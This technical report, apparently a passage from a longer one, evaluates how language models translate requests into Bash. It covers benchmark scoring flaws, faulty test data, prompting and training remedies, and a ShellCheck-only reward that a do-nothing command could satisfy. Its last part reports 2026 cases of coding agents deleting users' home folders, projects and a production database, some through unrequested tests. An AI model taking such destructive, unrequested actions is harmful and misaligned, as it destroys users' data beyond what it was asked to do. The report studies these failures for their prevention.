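To close the gaps, Jacobs and colleagues replaced Git with `rsync`, a file-copying utility that can also list the differences between two folders. They extended the monitoring to the whole system except `/proc`, `/sys`, `/dev`, `/run` and `/tmp`, which hold temporary or virtual files. Their version also detects changes to permissions and ownership, empty folders and symbolic links. InterCode-ALFA, Westenfelder and colleagues' corrected version of InterCode, had given invalid scores on 18 tasks because its monitoring missed such changes.

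They also dropped the fixed weights. Their software first checks whether the reference commands print something, change files or do both, and then scores the model accordingly:

```
output task:       S = similarity of the output
file-system task:  S = 1 − erf(d)
both:              S = half the sum of the two
```

The variable `d` is the number of changes that only one of the two commands made, so it includes both missed and extra changes. Similarity above the threshold counts as 1.

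Take a request to delete `old.txt`. The reference removes the file and does nothing else. The model's command removes it too, but first saves a copy as `old.bak`, so `d` is 1:

```
S = 1 − erf(1) = 1 − 0.84 = 0.16
```

Two unwanted changes would bring the score below 0.01. An attempt succeeds only if it scores 1, and a model must succeed in at least two of three attempts to get credit for the task.

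The new formula solves both problems with the fixed weights. Doing nothing on an output task now earns close to zero, and `mkdir -v` passes. But the formula may not penalize `ls;rm -rf /etc`, because listing files is an output task and the formula, as written, scores output tasks on their output alone. The wider monitoring would detect the loss of `/etc`, but the loss would not affect the score.

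The monitoring also misses some faults. As Jacobs and colleagues set it up, `rsync` reports a hard link as a new file, so it can't distinguish `ln report.txt backup.txt` from `cp report.txt backup.txt`, even though only `cp` makes a real backup. Because `/dev` isn't monitored, the command that removed empty folders and then deleted `/dev/null` would also pass. The method ignores access control lists (a finer kind of permission), running processes and network activity, so a command that did its job but also sent a copy of the files to a stranger would get a full score.

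Every change also has the same weight, so leaving behind an empty `old.bak` and deleting a customer database both score 0.16. Jacobs and colleagues suggest a separate safety score with penalties for changes to critical folders such as `/etc`, but say that one that catches everything dangerous would be hard to design.

### Errors in the test data

Even a perfect heuristic gives wrong scores if the reference command is wrong. The 224 test items in which Westenfelder and colleagues found so many faults are the whole of InterCode. They judged 113 of the pairs invalid. Eleven of these were duplicates, and the other 102 had at least one error:

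| Fault | Pairs |
|---|---|
| request only | 17 |
| command only | 24 |
| environment only | 18 |
| request and command | 29 |
| command and environment | 3 |
| all three | 11 |

In 67 pairs, or 30% of the test, the reference command either failed to run or did not do what the request described. On those pairs, a model could lose marks for a correct answer and gain them for repeating the mistake.

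They repaired 82 pairs, discarded the duplicates and 20 pairs that were beyond repair, and wrote new ones to reach 300 requests. Creating and checking the set took over 100 hours. They also found that a bug in the script that resets the containers between tasks had let the two file systems diverge, so identical commands could have produced different results.

The corrected data are much better but still contain errors. Jacobs and colleagues excluded twelve of the 300 tasks, including a request to send a message to all users, because the two reference commands contradicted each other or had no detectable effect. The data on the Hugging Face page have more problems. For "display a calendar for the next 3 months", both reference commands are `cal -3`, which shows last month, this month and next month. For "print running processes", the reference commands are `ps`, which lists only the processes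 of the current terminal session, and `ps -e`, which lists every process on the machine. One of the two commands for displaying the last five lines of a file prints them in reverse order. Some of these are matters of taste, but it would be reasonable for a heuristic to reject the last pair, and the test would count that as a mistake.

### Reading a published score

Two scores on the same test may not be comparable. According to PyPI's *InterCode-ALFA*, a page on the public index of Python software, the package uses GPT-4 as its judge by default but also offers a local model, an embedding or the original tf-idf method. Westenfelder and colleagues themselves used the embedding when they ranked models, although the GPT-4 judge had done better in their comparison. These questions help in judging a published figure:

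- Did anyone run the commands? If not, the figure measures how closely they resemble a reference.
- Which heuristic decided what was correct, and with what threshold or judge?
- Did the researchers test that heuristic on near misses, or only on unrelated commands?
- Which parts of the system did the software monitor, and did unwanted changes lower the score on every type of task?
- Did a person check the reference commands and run them in the test environment?
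- Is the figure a share of complete successes or an average of partial marks, and how many attempts did the model get?
- If the scoring involves a language model, did the researchers repeat it to see how much the result varies?

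## How often models get commands wrong, and what lowers the rate

In early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o was the best of the 11 models Westenfelder and colleagues tested. It got 74% of the requests in InterCode-ALFA right, compared with 68% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-3.5. The open models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, scored between 10% and 61%. Even GPT-4o got about one command in four wrong, and the researchers advised against ever running a generated command unchecked.

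A year later, Jacobs and colleagues tested their 22 open models, all small enough to run on one graphics card, on the same requests with ten prompts. Scores ranged from 6% to 82% of tasks solved, and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored highest. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved with the plainest prompt, which only asked for a translation into Bash.

| Family | 1–2 billion parameters | 3–4 billion | 7–8 billion | 12–14 billion | 27–32 billion |
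|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | – | 73 | 75 | 80 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5 | 44 | 59 | 64 | 74 | 63 |
| DeepSeek's versions of Qwen2.5 | 7 | – | 26 | 75 | 74 |
| Llama 3 | 21 | 52 | 71 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 | – | 50 | – | 67 | 70 |

Larger models usually do better within a family, but the family matters about as much as the size. Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters beat Gemma 3 with 27 billion. The largest models fitted on the graphics card only after heavy compression, which probably explains why several of them did no better than models half their size. DeepSeek had trained its versions of Qwen2.5 to imitate the reasoning of a much larger model, which made the small versions much less accurate but improved the large ones.

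These figures don't show that Qwen3-14B is better than GPT-4o, because the two studies tested models differently. Jacobs and colleagues gave each model three turns per attempt and showed it the output and exit status after each turn, while Westenfelder and colleagues scored a single translation, and they used different scoring rules. Llama-3.1-8B, which both groups tested with a plain prompt, scored 46% in the earlier study and 71% in the later one. Small gaps within the later study are also weak evidence that one model is better than another. With 288 scored tasks, chance alone can move a result near 80% by four or five points in either direction, and the 82% is the best of 220 combinations of model and prompt.

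Even a score of zero may be a poor measure of a model's ability. In *unix-ctf* (2026), a study of training models in Unix skills, Qwen3-8B solved none of 60 tasks from the original InterCode, and its output had zero similarity to the expected output on every task. The same model solved 75% of the InterCode-ALFA tasks in tests by Jacobs and colleagues. Zero similarity on every task suggests that the testing software never picked up the model's answers.

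### Frontier models in 2026

The evidence on newer frontier models comes from other tests and is uneven. *Meta-Tool* (Kumar, 2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 72% of 50 InterCode tasks. This doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4o, because a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and the paper cites the original InterCode, in which half the test pairs were faulty. In QuoteBench, frontier models passed 91% to 100% of tasks when Bash ran their commands directly. In KaliBench, which uses obscure tools and accepts only one answer per task, the best model scored 61.7% without documentation. Differences between the tests probably explain more of this spread than differences between the models.

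Agents run many commands, so even a low error rate adds up. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined an agent that fixes software bugs using only Bash. Depending on the model, 92.9% to 98.2% of its commands succeeded. With GPT-5 models, the rate was 94.3% to 95.8% and the agent ran about 14 commands per task, which works out to 0.6 to 0.8 failed commands per task. Such success rates normally count every command that ran without reporting an error, so they would include commands that did the wrong thing silently.

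Agents can often recover from a visible failure, and their results on longer tasks have improved quickly. Jacobs and colleagues cite a score of 8.3% for an agent running GPT-4.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult, multi-step command-line jobs. In October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on a later version of the test with 87.64%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 87.27%. These scores measure finished jobs and don't count the wrong commands an agent ran along the way.

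Whether Bash alone is enough for an agent depends on the model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared agents that had only Bash with agents that also had ready-made tools. Nemotron-3 550B, the largest of Nvidia's models in the study, did better with only Bash, by 3.6% on bug fixing and 5.6% on Terminal-Bench, and cost less to run. A Mistral model did 23.2% better on bug fixing with the full set of tools, but it also did better on Terminal-Bench with only Bash. The study concludes that ready-made tools help weaker models, which can't reliably express intended actions in Bash, and can hinder stronger ones.

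### How many of the errors are syntax errors

BashBench, which Yu and colleagues published in 2026, separates commands that fail to parse from commands that do the wrong thing, while InterCode-ALFA gives only one success rate. BashBench has 773 single-line tasks and 179 that call for a script. Several models have results on both tests. The right-hand column below uses the plain-prompt results of Jacobs and colleagues.

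| Model | Single-line commands that don't parse, BashBench | Tasks failed, InterCode-ALFA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.4% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.8% | 26% |

The two columns come from different tasks, so subtracting one from the other does not give the rate of semantic errors. But every model's failure rate is far higher than its syntax error rate, and on InterCode-ALFA the models could also correct a syntax error on their next turn. Most of the remaining failures are therefore probably semantic, apart from correct commands that the scoring rejected. Syntax errors also fall faster than failed tasks as models improve, dropping by a factor of 20 between the smallest Llama and Qwen2.5-14B, compared with a factor of three for failed tasks.

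A high rate of syntax errors can have causes other than poor knowledge of Bash. Only 25.1% of Qwen3-32B's scripts parsed on BashBench, but a compressed version of the same model solved 78% of the InterCode-ALFA tasks. Qwen3 models tend to write out their reasoning before they answer. Some of that text may have ended up in the scripts, or the model may have reached its length limit before finishing them.

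### The function rate on BashBench

Yu and colleagues check each command in three ways. They parse it with `bash -n`, run ShellCheck on it, and execute it in a functional test written for the task. A command passes the ShellCheck stage only if it parses and ShellCheck has nothing to report, not even a remark on style. These are some of the single-line results, in percent:

| Model | Parses | Passes ShellCheck | Passes functional test | Passes all three |
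|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84.22 | 21.99 | 89.91 | 20.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.37 | 32.99 | 93.01 | 30.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 94.57 | 45.67 | 92.88 | 42.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 97.54 | 51.75 | 93.01 | 49.42 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 82.66 | 75.15 | 45.41 | 26.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.84 | 67.92 | 93.01 | 65.33 |
| BashCoder-R1 | 100.00 | 95.99 | 93.01 | 90.04 |

The functional test passed some commands that Bash could not parse. Its scores make function look nearly solved, but they don't support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that models now differ mainly in what ShellCheck finds. Llama-3.2-3B passed the test on 719 tasks, but only 714 of its commands parsed, so at least five commands passed without parsing. For Llama-3.2-1B the number is at least 44.

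This could happen in a few ways. In a reply with several lines, the earlier lines may complete the task before Bash reaches the faulty one. The test may turn on an option such as `extglob`, which makes more commands valid. Or the test may pass regardless of what the command does, for instance because it checks a file that the test itself created. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the tests, often with stand-in files and programs, and revised any that failed until they passed. People then reviewed all 952. A test loosened until a correct command passes may also pass some wrong ones.

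The top score of 93.01% is just as odd. Seven models share it, and Yu and colleagues attribute it to 54 tasks that every model fails because the tests demand particular formatting or timing. Without those tasks, all seven would score 100%. One of them is Llama-3.2-3B, which failed about half of the tasks on InterCode-ALFA. BashBench's tasks may be easier, but that would not explain how commands that don't parse can pass. The function rate can identify a model that fails badly, such as Qwen3-Coder-30B, but it can't show that the others nearly always write commands that work. Running deliberately wrong commands through the tests, as QuoteBench did with damaged results, would show how many the tests reject.

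The parsing and ShellCheck rates avoid this problem because they don't depend on the functional tests. They also show that scripts are harder than single lines. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed ShellCheck on 63.13% of scripts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 58.66%, although nearly all of their scripts parsed. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's ShellCheck pass rate fell from 45.67% on single lines to 12.29% on scripts, partly because longer code has more places to trigger a warning.

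### Removing text around the command

Westenfelder and colleagues tried four remedies on the same models and requests. The figures are percentages of correct commands.

| Model | Plain prompt | Formatting stripped | First word restricted | 25 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 | 32 | 19 | 34 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17 | 49 | 39 | 47 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 53 | 51 | 56 | 40 |
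| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 10 | 35 | 5 | 36 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 21 | 50 | 6 | 44 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 26 | 58 | 6 | 50 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61 | 62 | 8 | 62 | 51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58 | 67 | – | 69 | – |
| GPT-4 | 68 | 68 | – | 73 | – |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 73 | – | 73 | – |

Stripping formatting means using a small program to extract the command from the first code block in the reply and discard everything else. This fixes replies that wrap a correct command in an explanation or code-block markers. The seven Llama and Qwen models gained 21 points on average and 32 at most. The stronger models gained almost nothing because they seldom add this extra text. GPT-4o lost a point, which could be due to chance.

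Restricting the first word forces the model to begin with a name from a list of known utilities. This rules out an opening such as "Here is the command", but the model can still choose the wrong utility, since `ln` and `cp` are presumably both on the list. The Llama models gained 5 to 22 points, less in each case than they gained from stripping the formatting. The Qwen models did much worse, with the 7B version falling from 61% to 8%. Westenfelder and colleagues don't explain the drop. Perhaps these models had learned to open every answer with a code-block marker and wrote poorly when they couldn't. It seems safer to let a model write its preamble and remove it afterwards.

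Fine-tuning means further training, here on the researchers' own pairs of requests and commands. The average gain was 11 points, about half the gain from stripping the formatting, and three models got worse after fine-tuning. Six of the seven models did better with the stripping program than with fine-tuning, which suggests that much of what they learned from the pairs was to reply with only the command.

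### Examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can show a model how to format its reply and which utilities suit which jobs. Most of the measured benefit seems to come from showing the format. Westenfelder and colleagues put 25 examples in the prompt, which raised the Llama and Qwen models' scores by 19 points on average, slightly less than stripping the formatting from replies did. Jacobs and colleagues were already extracting commands from code blocks, and in their tests adding one, three or five fixed examples changed the average score of 60% by no more than a point.

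Kumar found the same pattern with Llama-3.2-3B on the 50 InterCode tasks:

| | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 10% | 44% |
| With documentation | 50% | 54% |

The examples added 34 points without documentation, when they were the model's only guide to the expected reply, and four points, or two tasks, with documentation. Corrupting two of the five examples lowered the score by only one task.

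Format errors remained the main problem for this model even with both aids. Kumar classed 16 of the 23 remaining failures as invalid output and six as valid commands that did the wrong thing. In larger models, valid but wrong commands are the more common failure. Kumar's 64-token limit on replies may have caused some of the invalid output, since it could cut off a long command in the middle of a quoted string.

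Examples chosen automatically for each request lowered scores far more than fixed examples did. Jacobs and colleagues used software to find the five most similar requests in the NL2Bash corpus and add them to the prompt, along with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The average score across the 22 models fell from 60% to 37%. Gemma 3 12B dropped from 67% to 23%, while the large reasoning models lost much less.

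The most likely cause was the length of the examples. The software cut off any text beyond about 4,000 tokens, which truncated 55% of the retrieved examples, and models often continued the broken example instead of doing the task. Irrelevant examples also caused errors, including the earlier mix-up between `ln` and `cp`. The researchers acknowledge that these results count against only a simple form of retrieval.

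### Manual pages

Giving the model documentation addresses wrong and invented flags, which stripping the output or restricting its first word can't fix. In KaliBench, documentation more than doubled the share of exact commands. Kumar measured a ten-point gain for Llama-3.2-3B with five examples.

Jacobs and colleagues got the opposite result when software had to find the pages itself. With two manual pages for each request, the average fell from 60% to 56%. The search found a relevant page in only 23% of cases. A relevant page improved performance by 3.6 points and irrelevant ones lowered it by 6.4, which accounts for the fall:

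```
0.23 × 3.6  −  0.77 × 6.4  =  −4.1
```

At these rates, the search would have to find a relevant page in 64% of cases to match the plain prompt. To see what a perfect search could achieve, the researchers chose the pages by looking at the reference command. The average rose to 62%, only two points above the plain prompt. Qwen2.5-7B gained ten points, but the compressed Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.

Documentation may help mainly with tools a model barely knows, which would explain the difference from KaliBench. Most models have seen `find` and `grep` many times in training, so a long manual page adds little and takes up space. An agent can avoid the search problem by choosing the utility first and reading its help text on the machine. That text also matches the installed version.

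### Step-by-step reasoning and role play

Instructing small models to write out the steps before the command mostly failed to help. Jacobs and colleagues found that the average score fell from 60% to 56% and that 16 of the 22 models got worse. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 52% to 28%. Writing out the steps should reduce semantic errors, because the model can work out what each flag does before writing the command. But Llama models often wrote a script with comments in place of reasoning, and the comments didn't help them solve the task. The prompt was also contradictory, because its basic part included an instruction to answer directly.

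Gemma 3 4B, which analyzed the task and listed possible approaches before answering, improved from 50% to 59%. Qwen3 models, which reason without being told to, were the strongest family in the study and changed by three points at most. The result therefore applies to one instruction given to small models, so it doesn't show that reasoning is useless for writing commands.

Telling the model to act as a Linux expert raised the average to 62%. The smallest Llama rose from 21% to 31%, but most other changes were small. Nobody measured which kind of error the instruction removed. Jacobs and colleagues concluded that choosing a better model matters more than any of the prompts.

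### Training for ShellCheck

BashCoder-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that Yu and colleagues trained in three stages. It first learned from 676,524 Bash scripts mixed with more general text. It then learned from 12,334 requests, each with written reasoning and a command or script that had passed `bash -n` and ShellCheck. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. The score has three parts:

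```
reward = 0.3 × parses
       + 0.5 × ShellCheck finds nothing
       + 0.2 × correct format
```

Each part is scored 0 or 1. To score 1 on the last part, a reply must contain at least three steps of reasoning followed by a properly marked answer. Yu and colleagues gave ShellCheck the largest weight because they consider a script that parses but mishandles a filename with a space more dangerous than one that doesn't parse. The script that parses can do half its work before anyone notices the problem.

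The next table gives results in percent without and with the reinforcement learning. The earlier two stages are the same in both cases.

| | Single line, without | Single line, with | Scripts, without | Scripts, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 98.19 | 100.00 | 93.85 | 94.97 |
| Passes ShellCheck | 66.24 | 95.99 | 45.25 | 79.33 |
| Passes functional test | 91.85 | 93.01 | 90.50 | 93.85 |

In single-line tasks, 230 more commands passed ShellCheck, but only nine more passed the functional test. Fourteen more commands parsed, so better syntax alone could explain those nine. But the method could have gained at most nine, because every model fails 54 of the tasks. The ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 718 tasks, one fewer than BashCoder-R1 after all three stages.

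Reinforcement learning alone didn't achieve this. When Yu and colleagues skipped the first two stages, only 43.21% of single-line commands passed ShellCheck, slightly fewer than with the ordinary version of the model. For scripts, the pass rate was 26.26%, about twice the ordinary version's but far below the full method's.

### What a reward without a functional test can teach

During the last stage, the model writes eight answers to each request, and the training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025), which applies the same method to database queries, gives the basic formula:

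```
advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Only differences in reward within a group teach the model anything. Take three answers to the earlier request for deleting log files older than 30 days, all in the correct format:

| Answer | Reward | Does it do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| `find /srv/logs -type f -name *.log -mtime +30 -delete` | 0.5 | depends on the current folder |
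| `find /srv/logs -type f -name '*.log' -mtime 30 -delete` | 1 | no |
| `find /srv/logs -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete` | 1 | yes |

The reward helps the model learn to quote the pattern but not to use the plus sign correctly, because ShellCheck checks the command without reference to which files the user wanted to delete. Even the command `true`, which does nothing, would receive the full reward if three steps of reasoning came before it.

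If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), a study of training models to write code in less common programming languages, describes this risk when every answer compiles but none passes a test. BashCoder-R1 would have this problem more often as it improved, because once all eight answers are free of warnings, working and faulty commands earn the same reward.

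The reward can also favor the wrong answer. Some variables need to be split at the spaces, as in the example that opened this report:

```
opts='-i -h'
grep $opts error ./*.log       # works, but ShellCheck warns
grep "$opts" error ./*.log     # no warning, but grep rejects the flags
```

If both are correctly formatted, the working version scores 0.5 and the broken one scores 1. A Bash array, which stores the two flags as separate items, would pass ShellCheck and work with `grep`, but it scores no higher than the broken version. Yu and colleagues criticize a DeepSeek script for leaving a variable called `$grep_opts` unquoted. That script also failed its functional test, but if the variable was meant to hold several flags, adding quotes alone would not have fixed it.

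A reward based on results would address the missing plus sign. In *Reinforcing Code Generation*, a database runs each query, and the reward depends on the answer. The study assumes that if the answer is correct, so is the code. That assumption is riskier in Bash, where a command can print the right answer and also delete a folder. The test would also have to check the final state, in an environment with files that expose likely mistakes. For the log request, those files would include one like `edge.log`, which is between 30 and 31 days old.

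Preparing such environments is slow, but Yu and colleagues already had part of what they needed. When they assembled their training scripts, they had a model write an executable test for each one and ran it in a sandbox, an isolated area where a faulty script can do no harm. They could have made passing these tests a fourth part of the reward, but this would help only if the tests were strict. If the tests were as lenient as BashBench's appear to be, nearly every answer would pass, and the extra part would cancel out within each group.

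## Damage from commands run without a check

Most wrong commands do little harm. If `ls -r` lists a folder in the wrong order, the user can run another command. A wrong `rm` does lasting damage because no second command brings the files back. During 2026, several people reported that an agent had deleted a home folder or a whole project at once. The mistakes were often as small as a missing plus sign, but the commands ran with nothing to limit or undo them.

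### How a small error becomes a large loss

A file manager normally moves a deleted file to a recycle bin, from which the user can restore it, but `rm` removes the file's name and marks its space as free. Recovery software sometimes works, because the contents may stay on the disk until something overwrites them. It works less often on solid-state drives, because the operating system sends the drive a TRIM command listing the free blocks, and the drive may then erase them. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes a 2026 case in which an agent's deletion ran in the background for four minutes. Recovery tools could still list the files' names, but the contents were all zeros.

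An agent that notices its mistake can repair it only if a copy of the old files still exists. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tested a file system that takes snapshots while the agent works and holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents using it corrected their own mistakes in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects.

An agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. A program on Linux normally has the same rights as the user who started it, so an agent can delete whatever its user can. Agent software can add tighter limits. OpenAI says that its coding agent Codex, in automatic mode, runs commands freely in the project folder but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Full access mode removes those limits. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, writes that every deletion by Codex reported in mid-July happened in full access mode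 without a sandbox. That suggests the limits work, but it's hard to tell how well without knowing how many people use each mode.

A symbolic link can cause `rm` to delete files outside the intended folder. If `build/data` is a symbolic link to another folder, `rm -rf build/data` removes only the link. But `rm -rf build/data/*` deletes files in the folder it points to, because Bash follows the link when it expands `*`.

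Errors also grow when a later step assumes that an earlier one worked:

```
cp -a photos /mnt/backup; rm -rf photos       # deletes photos even if the copy failed
cp -a photos /mnt/backup && rm -rf photos     # deletes photos only if cp returned zero
```

If the disk fills up before the backup finishes, the first line destroys the only complete copy. Automatic steps can also spread an error. In *Claude Code ate my repo*, the blogger spikelab describes how Git lost its index, the list of files it tracks, and an automatic commit then left 876 files untracked. The files were still on the disk, so no data was lost, but the error took time to fix.

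### An empty variable in a path

Suppose a script empties a build folder whose name is in the variable `DIR`:

```
rm -rf "$DIR"/*
```

With `echo` in front, Bash expands the line as usual but only prints the result. This is safe here because the line contains no command substitution, redirection or second command.

```
DIR=/srv/build
echo rm -rf "$DIR"/*     # prints: rm -rf /srv/build/cache /srv/build/main.o

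DIR=""
echo rm -rf "$DIR"/*     # prints: rm -rf /bin /boot /dev /etc /home ... /usr /var
```

When `DIR` is empty, the path `"$DIR"/*` starts at `/`, the top of the file system, and the wildcard matches every visible folder there. The double quotes are correct but don't prevent this, and `bash -n` reports no error because the syntax is valid.

Bash by default replaces a misspelled variable name with an empty string. A variable can also be empty when an agent runs each command in a new Bash process, because a value set in one command, such as `DIR=/srv/build`, is lost before the next.

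GNU `rm` has a built-in protection against recursively deleting `/`, but the table shows how little that covers. `DIR` is empty in the first four rows, and the user is called sam.

| Command | What `rm` receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf "$DIR"` | an empty name | deletes nothing |
| `rm -rf "$DIR"/` | `/` | `rm` rejects it |
| `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` | `/bin`, `/boot`, `/dev` and so on | deletes everything the user has the right to delete |
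| `rm -rf "$DIR"/home` | `/home` | deletes whatever it can in all home folders |
| `rm -rf "$HOME"` | `/home/sam` | deletes the user's home folder |

In the third row, Bash expands the wildcard before `rm` starts, so none of the arguments is `/` and the protection doesn't apply. The CyberSec Guru's case involved `rm -rf /*` in a Linux system running inside Windows. The deletion continued into the Windows drives, which such a system shows as folders.

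Linux stops an ordinary user from deleting system folders such as `/bin`, so `rm` prints an error for each and moves on to `/home`, where it can delete the user's own documents. Those documents may have no other copy, whereas a fresh installation would restore most of the files that survive.

Leaving out the quotes can make an empty variable dangerous in a different way:

```
DIR=""
cd $DIR && echo rm -rf *     # prints: rm -rf Desktop Documents Downloads ...
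```

Bash drops the empty variable, so `cd` runs without an argument, goes to the home folder and returns zero. The `&&` was meant to stop the deletion if `cd` failed, but because `cd` succeeds, the deletion runs in the home folder.

The tilde caused similar losses in late 2025. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis of a log in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three arguments look like ordinary project folders, but the fourth is the home folder. In a second case, described by the software company Docker, the agent accidentally created a folder named `~`. When it later tried to remove that folder with `rm -rf ~`, the shell replaced the tilde with the path of the home folder. `rm -rf ./~` would have removed the intended folder.

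### Four losses in 2026

These accounts come from the people affected or from news reports about their posts. No independent party has published a full reconstruction of any case.

| Case | Request | What ran | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Shumer, July | a cleanup task on a Mac | `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox` | most files in the home folder | unknown |
| Reddit user, early August | a backup | `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"` | the Windows user folder | unknown |
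| Sebastien Guillemot, late August | a limit on the space agents use in `/tmp` | a test of a deletion script | 700 GB, the home folder | much of it |
| Reddit user, September | repairs to software for analyzing stock options | a deletion while rebuilding a test environment | 48,218 files and the Git history | not the Git history |

All four were semantic errors, since each command or script ran and deleted the wrong thing. They were probably also silent, because a completed `rm -rf` prints nothing and returns zero, though the exit status is not known in any of the four cases.

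Shumer, an investor and chief executive of OthersideAI, was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on July 10, the day after the model's release. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a second agent reviewing the work reportedly expanded `$HOME` wrongly and ran the command in the table on his Mac. Shumer stopped the command partway.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave OpenAI's explanation in a post quoted by Willison (2026). He said that in most of a "handful of reports", the user had turned on full access without a sandbox. The model tried to change `HOME` to use it as a temporary folder, but deleted the real home folder by mistake. Sottiaux was describing a pattern, but Techzine connects it to Shumer's case, and the command reported there matches it.

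The explanation doesn't include the commands. Bash offers at least one easy way to make this mistake:

```
HOME=/tmp/work bash -c 'echo rm -rf "$HOME"'     # prints: rm -rf /tmp/work
HOME=/tmp/work echo rm -rf "$HOME"               # prints: rm -rf /Users/sam
```

Both lines set `HOME` for a single command. In the first, the inner shell expands the variable after the change. In the second, the current shell expands it before the change, so the command receives the old value. The old value is also used when one command sets `HOME` and the next deletes `$HOME`, if each runs in a new shell. The mistake was assuming that `$HOME` already referred to the temporary folder. The case may not have involved Bash, because Macs use the zsh shell by default and it treats these lines the same way.

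OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but said they shouldn't happen even with full access, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The company promised more safeguards and said it would steer users toward safer permission settings. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists the later changes as an instruction not to reuse system variables, stricter checks on deletion commands, and more safety training. The `HOME` explanation doesn't cover every report from that week. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost a production database after the same model ran what Vaughan calls unprompted "destructive integration tests".

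A Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup, and it deleted the user's entire profile directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* explains the likely cause. The model was working in a Unix-style shell on Windows, where the folder `C:\Users` appears as `/c/Users`. It apparently mistook the unfamiliar path for a backup it had put in the wrong place, and tried to clean up. The shell was probably Bash, because Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows, writes paths this way.

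The command was written and quoted correctly, and it would have been harmless if the model had been right about the folder. Listing the folder first would have shown the user's documents. The post claims the whole drive was lost, but the technology site KOCPC points out that the user's screenshots show only that the user folder was deleted. That still included the desktop, documents and pictures.

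**Guillemot's home folder.** *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026) gives the fullest account of the four. Agents kept filling the disk with temporary files, so Guillemot asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own disposable part of `/tmp`. Fable wrote a script to detect which agents were still running, and Guillemot objected that it was too complicated. Fable then started an unrequested critical review of its own design. The review twice set off Anthropic's automatic safety filter, which switched the work to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8.

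Opus 4.8 noticed that a symbolic link in `/tmp` could cause a deletion to remove files elsewhere. It wrote a script that was supposed to delete only inside `/tmp`, then tested the script with the home folder as the target. The safeguard failed, and the script deleted the folder.

There were two errors here, one in the script and one in the test. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* blames the first on a "variable collision", which means that two parts of a program use the same name for different things. This is easy to do in Bash, because a function shares its variables with the rest of the script unless it declares them `local`. The following lines are an illustration and not Guillemot's script, whose programming language is unknown:

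```
dir=/tmp/agent-7
show_home() { dir=$HOME; echo "Home is $dir"; }
show_home
echo rm -rf "$dir"     # prints: rm -rf /home/sam
```

The second error was worse because a test of a safeguard has to be harmless if the safeguard fails. An empty folder outside `/tmp` would have tested the same rule. The switch to an older model may have contributed, as Tom's Hardware suggests, but nobody ran the same job with Fable for comparison.

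Guillemot recovered much of what was lost. Many files were on GitHub, and pieces of others survived in session logs, `/tmp` and extra working copies. Codex, the agent from the Shumer case, reassembled the fragments.

TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted 48,218 files from a live project. The source is a Reddit post that its author has since removed. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, most of the repairs went well until the agent rebuilt a testing environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links from one folder to another. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository beyond repair, and Reddit users criticized the lack of a remote backup.

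At that speed, about 470 files disappeared every second, too fast for anyone to step in. SC Media UK doesn't name the command or the shell, so this may have been a Windows shell or a script in another language. A list kept by yurukusa, the developer of a safety add-on for Claude Code, includes a similar report that did involve Linux tools on Windows. That report describes an agent that followed a junction out of a project and deleted the entire user folder.

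### Why these reports give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many commands agents ran and how many did damage. Nobody outside the companies knows how many ran, and the reports are a poor guide to how many did damage. People post about losing a home folder but rarely about losing one old log file, and they can't post about a loss they haven't noticed. Well-known victims also attract more coverage. The AI Incident Database lists four reports for Shumer's case alone.

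Three of the four cases in the table involved Claude models, but this doesn't show that Claude is more dangerous than its competitors. It may have had more users who gave it wide permissions, or more users who post on Reddit.

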